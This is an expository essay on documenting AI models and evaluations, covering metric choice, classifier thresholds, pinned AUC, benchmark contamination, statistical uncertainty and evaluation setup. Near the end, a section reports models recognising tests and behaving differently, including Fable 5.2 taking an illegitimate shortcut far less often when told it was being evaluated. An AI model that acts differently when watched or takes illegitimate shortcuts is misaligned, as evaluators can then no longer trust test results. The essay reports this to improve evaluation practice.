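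Chmielinski and colleagues suggest that providers of cancer-detection software should mainly report sensitivity, also called recall, because missing a cancer is so harmful. They think accuracy may be the best main metric for a spam filter, because losing a genuine email can be as bad as letting spam through. But many people consider losing the genuine email worse. Both views are reasonable, and a developer can't tell from the word "accuracy" which one a provider holds, so a provider that tailors its metrics also needs to explain why it chose them.

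Even when providers explain their choice of metrics, a developer can't rank two toxicity classifiers if one comes with a false positive rate and the other with an accuracy figure. Providers can partly solve this by publishing the four counts in the confusion matrix along with their preferred metric. The developer can then calculate any of the usual metrics for both products, at the thresholds the providers used. The comparison is still only fair if the test data are similar.

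### The arguments for transparency

Mitchell and colleagues hope that model cards will help developers compare candidate models by how they treat different groups as well as by average performance. Arnold and colleagues add an economic argument for documentation, from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons". When buyers can't distinguish good products from bad ones, they won't pay extra for quality, and sellers of good products have less reason to stay in the market. A provider with a good service therefore has a reason to show its quality.

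Model documentation works only if buyers read it and can believe it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on its authors' honesty, and they doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. A provider can therefore still make a poor model look good. Arnold and colleagues address this by defining each metric precisely enough for a client to repeat the test.

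Documentation is also meant to prevent misuse. *Datasheets for Datasets* argues that accidental misuse is more likely when developers aren't experts in machine learning or in the field where they apply it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* compares the list of ruled-out uses to the warning labels on food and toys. But *Datasheets for Datasets* accepts that nobody can foresee every use, and *FactSheets* accepts that clients may ignore the stated purpose, innocently or otherwise. A list of prohibited uses without reasons helps least with uses nobody foresaw. A reason, like the one about how people labelled the smiles, can still guide a developer whose use isn't on the list.

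Accountability is a third aim. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people harmed by a model might use its card to seek a remedy, and Arnold and colleagues want records that show which version of a service was running on any past date. Chmielinski and colleagues call documentation necessary but not sufficient for accountability, and argue that it should be mandatory. Documentation can also make clients more accountable. If a provider's documentation clearly rules out automatic moderation and a client does it anyway, the client bears more of the blame. Providers therefore have some incentive to write very broad warnings, which protect them without telling developers much.

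Documentation can also help the people who write it, even if no client reads it. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating datasheets because creators wouldn't have to think through the answers if a program filled them in. Arnold and colleagues, by contrast, look forward to automating nearly the whole FactSheet, which would save work and make the records harder to tamper with. The two approaches can be combined. Software can reliably log which test set and threshold a team used, but someone on the team has to write down why they chose them, preferably when they make the choice.

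A little evidence suggests that prompting people in this way has an effect. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built a tool that nudges data scientists to fill in a model card while they are still developing the model. In a study with 16 participants, those who had the tool considered the model's context and ethical problems more deliberately. The study was small and took place in a lab, so it can't show whether data scientists would keep doing this when facing a release deadline.

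## Why should documentation give the reasons for its metrics?

Whoever picks a metric decides which errors matter and, often without noticing, assumes how common each kind of case is. A client developer who cares about different errors or has different data has to adjust for those choices before she can apply the score to her own product. She can do this only if the provider has documented them. For a simple classifier, the adjustment then takes a few lines of arithmetic.

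### When toxic comments are rare

Imagine that a provider tests a toxicity classifier on 10,000 comments, half of them toxic. The classifier catches 90% of the toxic comments (a recall of 0.90) and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones (a false positive rate of 0.05). A client then runs it on a gardening forum where 1% of comments are toxic. If both rates stay the same, the results for 10,000 comments look like this:

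| | Balanced test set | Gardening forum |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmless comments | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. About 19 in 20 flags are right on the test set, but only about 3 in 20 are right on the forum, so a moderator reviewing flagged comments there would read more than five harmless ones for every toxic one. Accuracy is higher on the forum, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this problem. Accuracy is also a useless target there, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

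The client can do the same conversion for any site. A flag multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by recall divided by the false positive rate, which here is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. On the balanced set, the odds start at 1 to 1 and become 18 to 1. On the forum, they start at 1 to 99 and become 18 to 99, which is the 15.4% in the table. For half the forum's flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 99, which at the same recall means a false positive rate of about 0.9% instead of 5%.

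The provider may have had a good reason to balance the test set. A random sample of 10,000 forum comments would contain only about 100 toxic ones, which is too few to measure recall reliably. But that doesn't justify using the balanced set to measure precision. If the provider explained that it had balanced the set to measure recall, the client would know to recalculate the precision for her own site.

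The conversion assumes that recall and the false positive rate carry over, and they may not. Gardeners write a lot about killing slugs, and a classifier trained on news comments might flag those comments more often than it flags ordinary news discussion.

The scores themselves need the same correction. Perspective's scores are normalised against a dataset in which half the comments are toxic. If they were accurate probabilities for that dataset, a score of 0.9 would mean odds of 9 to 1 that a comment is toxic. The same comment would have a 50% chance of being toxic on a site where 10% of comments are toxic, and about an 8% chance on the gardening forum. Even these estimates are optimistic, since Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the scores don't correspond to the prevalence of toxic comments, their severity, the agreement among labellers or any other real quantity.

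### Which mistake costs more

A client can count how many of her comments are toxic, but she has to judge how bad it is to miss a toxic comment or to flag a harmless one. A provider that recommends a threshold has already made that judgement for her.

Costs and thresholds are easiest to relate when the scores are calibrated, meaning that 70% of comments scoring 0.7, for example, are toxic. Let p be a comment's score, C_FP the cost of hiding a harmless comment, and C_FN the cost of leaving a toxic one up. Correct decisions cost nothing.

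- If the site hides the comment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- If the site leaves it up, it makes a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN.

Hiding is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN. Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the site should hide the comment when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The owners of a homework-help site for children might think a missed toxic comment is nine times as bad as a wrongly hidden one, so their threshold for hiding comments is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. The owners of a political debate forum, whose members leave when their arguments disappear, might think a wrongly hidden comment is nine times as bad as a missed toxic one, so their threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. When a comment scores 0.5, the homework site should hide it and the forum should leave it up.

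By the same formula, a threshold of t makes sense if hiding a harmless comment is t / (1 − t) times as bad as missing a toxic one. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. The Coral Project's default of 0.8 implies that hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as missing a toxic one, and a site owner who never changes the setting has accepted that ratio, probably without knowing it.

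Many sites can also ask a moderator to check a comment. If a moderator is always right and each check is half as bad for the debate forum as a missed toxic comment, the forum should send comments that score between 0.5 and about 0.94 to a moderator and hide only those that score higher. The best threshold for hiding therefore depends on whether a moderator is available, so the provider should state that assumption too.

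All this works only if the scores are calibrated, and a developer can sometimes tell from published results that they aren't. Of the comments that the classifier with 93.5% accuracy scored above 0.8, only 64% were toxic, whereas with calibrated scores at least 80% would have been. For this classifier, she should compare the errors at different thresholds instead of putting her costs straight into the formula. She can do that only if the provider publishes results for more than one threshold. Jigsaw published guidance on thresholds for Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that those thresholds had been validated only for particular tasks and collections of text. Researchers who used the tool mostly chose their own thresholds and often didn't report them.

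### One attempt or five

Language models can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so testers often run each task several times. They can summarise the same runs in very different ways. The table is for a hypothetical model with a 0.6 chance of success on every attempt, independent of the other attempts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Product that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 0.6 | 60% | A chatbot whose users see a single answer and can't check it |
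| At least one success in five | 1 − 0.4^5 | 99% | A coding tool that tests five attempts and keeps one that works |
| Five successes in five | 0.6^5 | 8% | An agent that has to handle five refunds in a row without a mistake |

The 99% figure is useful only to a product that can recognise a correct answer. A coding tool that had no tests and picked one of its five attempts at random would be right 60% of the time.

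The three measures also depend on how independent the runs are. If a model always solved the same 60% of the tasks and never solved the rest, all three would be 60%. Real models usually fall between that case and full independence, so a client can't work out the other two figures from the average. She needs the provider to publish the measure that fits her product, or the results of each run.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, explains its choice of metric for the coding benchmark FrontierCode. It runs each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort, averages the five results, and reports the average for the best-scoring level (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The score therefore estimates the quality of a single attempt at that level, and a client who uses a cheaper setting should expect worse results.

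### Pinned AUC and the Perspective card

In these examples, a client who knew the assumptions could correct the number herself. The sample model card for Perspective's toxicity classifier used a more complicated metric, pinned AUC. The metric's developers later found a flaw in it that few readers could have spotted.

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is a perfect ordering and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which suits a provider whose clients all choose their own.

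Calculating AUC separately for each group can hide bias. Suppose harmless comments containing the word "gay" score 0.6 and toxic ones score 0.9, while harmless comments without the word score 0.1 and toxic ones score 0.5. Each group's AUC is perfect because its toxic comments all score higher than its harmless ones. But any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comments without the word also hides every harmless comment that contains it.

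Jigsaw's researchers introduced pinned AUC in 2018 to detect this problem. They take the comments that mention a group, add an equal number drawn at random from the whole test set, and calculate the AUC of the mixture. If harmless comments about the group score higher than toxic comments about other things, the pinned AUC falls.

A year later the same team published a critique of its own metric. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, show that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four ordinary AUCs. Each one compares harmless comments from one source with toxic comments from the same source or the other. Its weight is its share of all the possible pairs of a harmless and a toxic comment:

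weight = (harmless comments from source A × toxic comments from source B) / (all harmless comments × all toxic comments)

If half the comments from both sources are toxic, each comparison has a weight of 25%. If the group has a different share of toxic comments, the weights shift, and the score changes even though the model hasn't.

Borkan and colleagues showed this on Jigsaw's artificial test set of about 77,000 comments. The word "gay" appeared in 1,514 of them, half toxic and half harmless. They removed a random half of the harmless ones, which left 1,136 comments, two-thirds of them toxic. Averaged over 100 such random removals, the pinned AUC of Perspective's first toxicity model for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91.

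The table shows how that can happen. The weights follow from the formula, and the AUCs in the last column are invented values that roughly reproduce the two published scores.

| Harmless comments from | Toxic comments from | Weight before removal | Weight after removal | Invented AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | Whole test set | 25% | 26% | 1.00 |
| "Gay" comments | "Gay" comments | 25% | 23% | 0.90 |
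| Whole test set | "Gay" comments | 25% | 34% | 1.00 |
| "Gay" comments | Whole test set | 25% | 17% | 0.58 |
| **Pinned AUC** | | **0.87** | **0.91** | |

The fourth comparison exposes the bias because it checks whether harmless comments about gay people score higher than toxic comments in general. Its weight drops by about a third, while the weight of the third comparison, on which a model with this bias does well, rises by about a third.

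The change also made Jigsaw's work to reduce this bias look less effective. The score of the later version, which was trained for that purpose, rose only from 0.96 to 0.97, so the measured improvement between the two versions shrank from 0.09 to 0.06. In other data, the distortion can instead make a model look more biased than it is.

The card's own figures were sound because its artificial test set had the same share of toxic comments for every group. But Mitchell and colleagues didn't explain in the card that the metric needed this. They described pinned AUC as a threshold-agnostic measure of how well the model separates toxic from non-toxic comments for each group, against a background of other groups. They added that the artificial data included both toxic and harmless statements about a variety of groups, but a set with two toxic comments for every harmless one would also meet that description.

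In real comments containing the word "gay", the harmless share is often low, which is partly why Borkan and colleagues chose the word. So a developer who repeated the test on her own site would probably have got a flattering score from exactly the data that made the test necessary. It is hard to blame the people who wrote the card, which appeared before the critique. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw worked on both papers, so the problem probably wasn't known yet. But the 2018 paper on pinned AUC had assumed equal shares, and the card could have stated that assumption in one more sentence: "This metric is valid only if every group has the same share of toxic comments."

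Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed replacements in a companion paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Three of them are AUCs much like the last three comparisons in the table, reported separately so that nothing depends on the weights. Each points to a different problem:

- A low AUC within the group means that the model can't tell toxic from harmless comments about that group.
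- A low AUC for the group's harmless comments against other toxic ones means that clients will probably hide harmless comments about the group.
- A low AUC for the group's toxic comments against other harmless ones means that clients will probably miss abuse of the group.

The other two metrics, called average equality gaps, detect shifts too small to change the ordering. If a model gives harmless comments about a group a score of 0.5, other harmless comments 0.2 and all toxic comments 0.9, every AUC is perfect. Yet a client who hides comments scoring above 0.4 would hide every harmless comment about the group. The equality gap for harmless comments would reveal the difference. The paper also includes a case that all five metrics miss, in which a group's scores are more spread out than everyone else's but have the same average. A client who knows this can check the spread herself.

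### Reasons that expire

A good reason for using a metric can stop being true. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and its score is the share of problems for which the change passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 because the original SWE-bench included unfair tests and vague descriptions. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept those that seemed sound. Providers then widely used the score to show how well their models could program.

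OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause. It examined 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

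A model that solved every problem in the set except those 82 would score 83.6%, so the best models were close to the highest score a model could earn fairly. Some also earned points unfairly because they had seen the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a detail it had memorized from the project's release notes. OpenAI could get every model it tested for this exposure to reproduce the original fix or the exact problem description for at least some tasks.

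The SWE-bench Verified score was a reasonable measure of programming ability in 2024, but by 2026 it partly measured how much of the test a model had memorised. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A provider that had written "we report this score because it is the industry standard" could have kept that sentence throughout. If it had written "because the tests accept correct solutions and models haven't seen them", the audit would have shown that the reason no longer held.

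OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the reason for that choice also no longer holds. The best score on the benchmark's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Fixing the tests wouldn't be enough for every client, because a project may still not want a change that passes good tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes to SWE-bench Verified problems. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. They also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually merged, so METR divided the models' acceptance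 rates by 68%. This adjustment reduced the gap between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer from 35 percentage points to 24. METR published both figures and explained its preference, so a reader who disagrees can use the other one.

The study covered only three projects and models released up to late 2025. The models had one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewers as a human programmer would. METR concludes that the benchmark score overstates how useful the models are without further help, not that they can't write acceptable code.

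Cognition built FrontierCode around this gap. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, along with criteria for deciding whether they would merge a solution. A solution that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. In one task, a model had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text, but the warnings would be split if someone later changed where the function sends them, so the maintainer treated this as a blocker.

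Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) changed the benchmark's standards by adding larger tasks, more blockers and extra emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the user has mentioned only one place. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, and Kimi K3's fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, though neither model had become worse. A developer who compared one model's old score with the other's new score would reach a badly wrong conclusion, so documentation has to give the benchmark's version along with the reason for using it.

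Updating the model can also undermine the reason for choosing a metric or threshold. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers rescored a standard collection of text prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Clients who had carefully chosen a threshold for the earlier version would have needed to check it again, but Jigsaw hadn't published a list of changes from which they could have learned this.

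### A way to record the choice

The most thorough method for choosing metrics comes from medical imaging. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) found that common practice in the field was often poorly justified and that scientists passed bad habits on to the next generation. Seventy-three experts agreed on the paper's recommendations through five workshops and nine surveys.

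In their method, a researcher first fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of the properties that affect which metrics are suitable, and then follows a flowchart from those answers to a set of metrics. For example, software that outlines a tumour for radiotherapy has to trace the boundary accurately, while software that tracks moving cells mainly needs to find their centres. The same type of neural network could do both jobs, but each job needs different metrics. A companion paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), lists the mistakes the method is meant to prevent.

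Maier-Hein and colleagues wrote for researchers who are choosing metrics, but a completed fingerprint would also be a good record for a client. Much of it applies beyond images. A provider of a toxicity classifier might record:

| Question | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| How common are toxic comments? | 10% in the test set, often about 1% on clients' sites | Give recall and the false positive rate, and tell clients to recalculate precision |
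| Which mistake is worse? | Publishers mind losing a harmless comment more | Report the two kinds of error separately |
| How reliable are the labels? | Labellers disagreed on 200 of the original 1,200 comments | Report results with and without the disputed comments |
| Do clients use the scores or only a yes-or-no decision? | Both | Test calibration and report several thresholds |

When some mistakes are worse than others, Maier-Hein and colleagues generally recommend expected cost, which multiplies each type of error by its cost and adds up the results. Accuracy is the special case in which all errors cost the same. The classifier tested on 1,000 comments illustrates the difference. It wrongly flagged 45 comments and missed 20 at a threshold of 0.8, and wrongly flagged 90 and missed 10 at 0.6. In the table, each site's less serious mistake costs 1 and its more serious one costs 9.

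| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.6 | No classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Cost to the homework site | 225 | 180 | 900 |
| Cost to the debate forum | 425 | 820 | 100 |

Choosing by accuracy would give every site a threshold of 0.8, but the homework site would do better with 0.6, and the debate forum would do better with no automatic hiding than with either threshold. *Metrics Reloaded* also includes a metric for that last comparison, net benefit, which estimates whether acting on a model's output does more good than harm.

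The experts admit that nobody has a way to measure whether one set of metrics is better than another, so the support for their method comes from their agreement and from examples. A fingerprint also takes effort to complete. Still, four rows like those above would fit on a one-page model card, and they would let each of these sites find out that the provider's preferred threshold was wrong for it.

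### Could the provider have made up the reason afterwards?

Some providers surely calculate several metrics, publish the most flattering and then think of a reason for choosing it. A reader usually can't tell this from the wording, but she can check whether the reason holds up, provided that it commits the provider to something.

The reason "We report accuracy because it is a standard measure of overall performance" could be given for any popular metric, and no result could count against it. By contrast, "We chose a threshold of 0.8 because publishers mind losing a harmless comment more than missing a toxic one" makes a claim about publishers that could be false. Readers can also use the published counts to work out how far this claim supports the threshold. Hiding comments automatically is worthwhile only if losing 45 harmless comments is less bad than missing the 80 toxic ones that the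 classifier catches, so losing a harmless comment can be at most about 1.8 times as bad as missing a toxic one.

So the reason is right for a publisher who minds losing a harmless comment slightly more, but wrong for one who minds twice as much, and the provider didn't specify how much more. A developer can discover this whether the provider thought of the reason before or after the test.

A checkable reason names a condition that could be false and comes with the numbers or data needed to test it. Pinned AUC could be checked even though its model card left out the condition, because the formula, test set and models were all public. This allowed its developers to show where the metric failed.

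FrontierCode has each task's author document the reason for every criterion, then try to pass with a deliberately bad solution and to fail with a good but unusual one. If the bad solution passes or the good one fails, the criteria need more work. But Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, so outsiders can't repeat these checks and have to trust a company that sells a coding agent. Publishing a few retired tasks with their criteria would help, and Cognition has already published one example.

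Readers can check the reason given for a metric without learning that the provider left out nine others. A dated test plan, written before the results came in, would make it harder to choose metrics by their results, and so would publishing the counts of correct and incorrect predictions at many thresholds. For a simple classifier, full counts and a good description of the test data would be more useful than any explanation of why the provider prefers recall.

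That remedy works less well for a benchmark such as FrontierCode, whose score depends on many judgements about what a maintainer would refuse to merge. A developer who wants quick prototypes may not care whether every line of a warning goes through the same function. She can discount that failure because Cognition explained why the maintainer counted it.

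## What must a provider say about its tests before release?

Even when a provider explains why it chose a metric, a developer still needs to know how it ran the test. The evaluation setup is everything besides the model that affects a score, such as the test data, prompts, tools, limits and grader. For a toxicity classifier, this is mostly labelled comments and a threshold. The setup for a language model that works through long tasks is far more complicated, and changing it can change the score by more than the difference between two competing models.

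### One score and what it leaves open

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its new Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. This benchmark tests whether a model can plan a scientific investigation, carry it out by typing commands into a computer, and check its own work. Fable 5 scored 24.7%, according to Vellum, a company that makes tools for AI developers.

A developer building an assistant for a chemistry lab might assume that Fable 5.1 will finish about half of her tasks. The number alone doesn't support that, because it depends on all of the following:

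| What the provider should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version and part (split) of the benchmark | Benchmark authors add and remove tasks, and some parts are easier than others |
| Model configuration | Safeguards can block or redirect some requests |
| Prompts | Hints or worked examples can raise the score |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | They control how much the answers vary between runs |
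| Tools | A model that can search the web or run code can solve more tasks |
| Limits on time and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | A model that runs out of either fails, even if it was on the right track |
| Attempts | One success in five tries is easier than success on the first |
| Grader | A program, a person and another model may judge the same answer differently |
| Who ran the test | The provider has a stake in the result |
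| Training on the test items | The model may have memorised the answers |
| Uncertainty | Another sample of tasks would have given another score |

Safeguards can have a large effect on test results. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are two forms of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to all users, while Mythos is for approved organisations. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. R&D World (2026) attributes the gap to Fable's safety filter, which sometimes hands a task over to an older model, Opus 4.8, partway through. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because of these handovers, and its chart gives a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. A ProgramBench score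 for Fable 5 would therefore at least partly measure the fallback model.

A provider should say whether it tested the product that clients will receive. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1. It also warns that Fable's filters will block some harmless cybersecurity requests. A developer building a course for security students needs to know both facts.

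The effort setting, which controls how long a model works on a problem, also affects its scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, found that Fable 5.1 scored between 58 and 66 on its Intelligence Index across five effort settings. The highest setting used 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest and cost $3.76 per task. The next one down scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task. A developer who reads the top score and chooses the cheapest setting will get noticeably weaker results.

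A different setup doesn't always change the result much. Opus 5 scored 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science in Anthropic's own test and 30.0% on the public leaderboard, which used Anthropic's coding agent and three attempts per task. The close match is reassuring, but a developer can see it only because there are two results to compare.

### How much is a two-point lead worth?

Suppose model A answers 82% of a 500-question test correctly and model B answers 80%. The standard error of each score, which measures how much the score would typically vary between samples of questions, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. That gives 1.72 percentage points for A and 1.79 for B.

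If each model answered its own random set of questions, the samples would be independent and the standard error of the difference would be √(1.72² + 1.79²), or 2.48 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is about 5 points. The interval for A's true lead would then run from −2.9 to 6.9 points, so B might well be the better model. Narrowing the interval to 2 points each way would take about 3,000 questions per model.

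Usually, though, both models answer the same questions, and a developer can compare them question by question. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't contribute to the difference. Let b be the number that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. A's lead is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. The fewer questions the models disagree on, the narrower the interval:

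| Only A right | Only B right | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 72 | 2 points | −2.9 to 6.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 2 points | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| 15 | 5 | 2 points | 0.3 to 3.7 |

The first row is what we would expect if the two models' successes were independent, so pairing gains nothing. In the last row, A is probably better, though perhaps only slightly. The scores are 82% and 80% in all three cases, so a developer can't tell which case applies unless the provider publishes either the result for each question or the paired interval.

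Vellum gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for the Terminal-Bench-Science scores. Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 23.6 points, and the margin of error on that difference is at most about 12.5 points, so the lead is real. Vellum goes too far in saying that the doubling of Fable 5's score "survives any reasonable error bar". The score did improve, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3. Opus 5's 6.6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be chance, because the margin of error there is at least 9.7 points unless a paired comparison narrows it.

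### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A test can give a precise score and still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks for construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is said to measure. The review started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 from six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522 by removing papers that didn't test language models' abilities. Twenty-nine experts then read the 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

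The experts recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors concluded:

- 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 12% took their questions only from whatever datasets were easily available.
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
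- 53% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Bean and colleagues show that taking test questions from a convenient source can give misleading results. AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on it might not predict how well a model handles the awkward figures in a company's invoices.

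They also apply their advice to GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems. They consider it generally valid as a test of school maths, but its creators described it as a probe of "informal reasoning ability", and the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they had seen the originals in training. A provider therefore has much better grounds for reporting a GSM8K score as "school maths" than as "reasoning".

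*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical check from psychology. If several benchmarks measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these benchmarks should also agree more closely with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities, such as writing (discriminant validity). If they don't, the maths benchmarks may mostly measure general capability.

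In the review by Bean and colleagues, reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review and everything after 2024, so it misses many of the tests in current announcements. Its main recommendation is that benchmark authors explain how their tasks and scoring connect to the ability they claim to measure. Despite the review's limits, it is reasonable to expect the same of providers, who choose which tests to publish.

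Test results can depend on the task the model is given, even when the prompts seem to test the same thing. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) checked a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for stereotypes about Christian and Muslim men and women. They varied the occupation, wording, sampling settings and type of document, for a total of 3,200 combinations. When the model continued a story, stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of the texts about each group. When it wrote a memo for a human resources department, they appeared in less than 5% of the texts about each group. A provider could honestly publish either result, but if it said only "we tested for stereotypes", the developer of a story-writing app wouldn't know which one she had.

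### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If the model then behaves differently, the test no longer predicts what clients will see.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, measures how often the model internally treated a simulated situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that this had happened. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

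The model could have become more careful, more suspicious or just more talkative, so the 43% doesn't mean that it hid bad behaviour in 43% of the tests. In a post, cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction, so readers can't tell how much to adjust the other results.

A quick experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and telling a model about a test isn't the same as letting it work that out. If the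 pattern held more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 easily recognised would understate how often it takes shortcuts in ordinary work by a factor of about five.

Providers could run this comparison themselves and publish both rates. The comparison matters most for tests of behaviour, such as honesty or following rules. On an ordinary maths test, a model that suspects it is being tested usually has less reason to answer differently.

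### Evaluation Cards

Most of these details are scattered across announcements, system cards, leaderboards and papers, if anyone has published them. In June 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a research network of more than 500 people, released Evaluation Cards, a website that gathers published scores and marks what is missing from each.

To decide what information should accompany a score, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found 748 candidate papers and kept 52 that proposed ways to run or report AI evaluations. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations from these papers and sorted them by stage, from designing a test to publishing its results. The team also interviewed people who run evaluations or use them in policy work, partly to refine their website.

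The paper's abstract gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results, but its body gives 12 and 101,955. The larger numbers are probably right, because the table of participants lists 12 people and EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, a guide to the website, also gives 101,955 results. None of the 12 participants' job descriptions mentions building applications on other companies' models, so the interviews provide little evidence of what client developers want.

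The website replaces a simple label such as "GPT-5, MATH, 99.4%" with a path of five levels:

1. **Family:** a group of related benchmarks, here those based on the MATH problems.
2. **Composite:** a collection that combines several benchmarks, here the one by Artificial Analysis.
3. **Benchmark:** the particular test, here MATH-500.
4. **Split:** a part of that test, here advanced maths.
5. **Metric:** the scoring rule, here accuracy.

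The path tells a developer that the 99.4% is for advanced maths problems in one version of the test, not for mathematics in general. It doesn't tell her how the tester ran the model. For that, the website adds four signals:

| Signal | Question | How the website answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | Looks for basic settings, such as temperature and maximum output length |
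| Completeness | Is there enough information to interpret the score? | Calculates how much of a 28-field form about the benchmark has an answer |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Separates the provider's results from other people's and lists risks linked to the benchmark |
| Comparability | Can the reader compare two scores? | Flags scores for the same model and test that differ by more than 5% of the scale |

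The default view shows the signals in plain language. If the temperature is missing, for example, readers see that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. The website doesn't give grades, and Reuel and colleagues warn that a fully documented test can still be a bad one.

### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues ran these checks on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. All three main results look bad, but some are more informative than others.

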